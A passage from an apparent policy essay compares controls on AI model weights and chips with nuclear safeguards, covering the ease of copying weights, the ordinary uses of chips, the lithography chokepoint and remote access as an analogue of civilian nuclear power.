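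AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. A state that wants more plutonium has to produce or buy it, and inspectors can weigh what it has. Controls on model weights have to work before the first leak, while nuclear safeguards can still be useful after some material has gone missing.

Chips are physical, like fissile material, but they are a poor match for it. Hardly anyone outside governments and the nuclear industry needs highly enriched uranium, so any unexplained stock is suspicious. Universities, hospitals and online shops have ordinary uses for AI chips, so only large numbers of them stand out. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A large data centre could also break MIRI's training limit within hours, so checks that work for plutonium would be far too slow.

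Chips may be easier to control than uranium in one respect. Many countries have uranium, while the most advanced chips depend on a single maker of lithography machines. This advantage will last only while other countries cannot build equivalent machines and developers still need the best chips.

Finally, nuclear power stations can supply electricity without giving a state nuclear weapons, which helped persuade many states to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Remote access to AI could play a similar role, because users benefit from a model without receiving its weights. But the provider can end that access at any time, as foreign customers learned when the American government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable. A state that gave up developing its own advanced AI would probably want a stronger guarantee of access.
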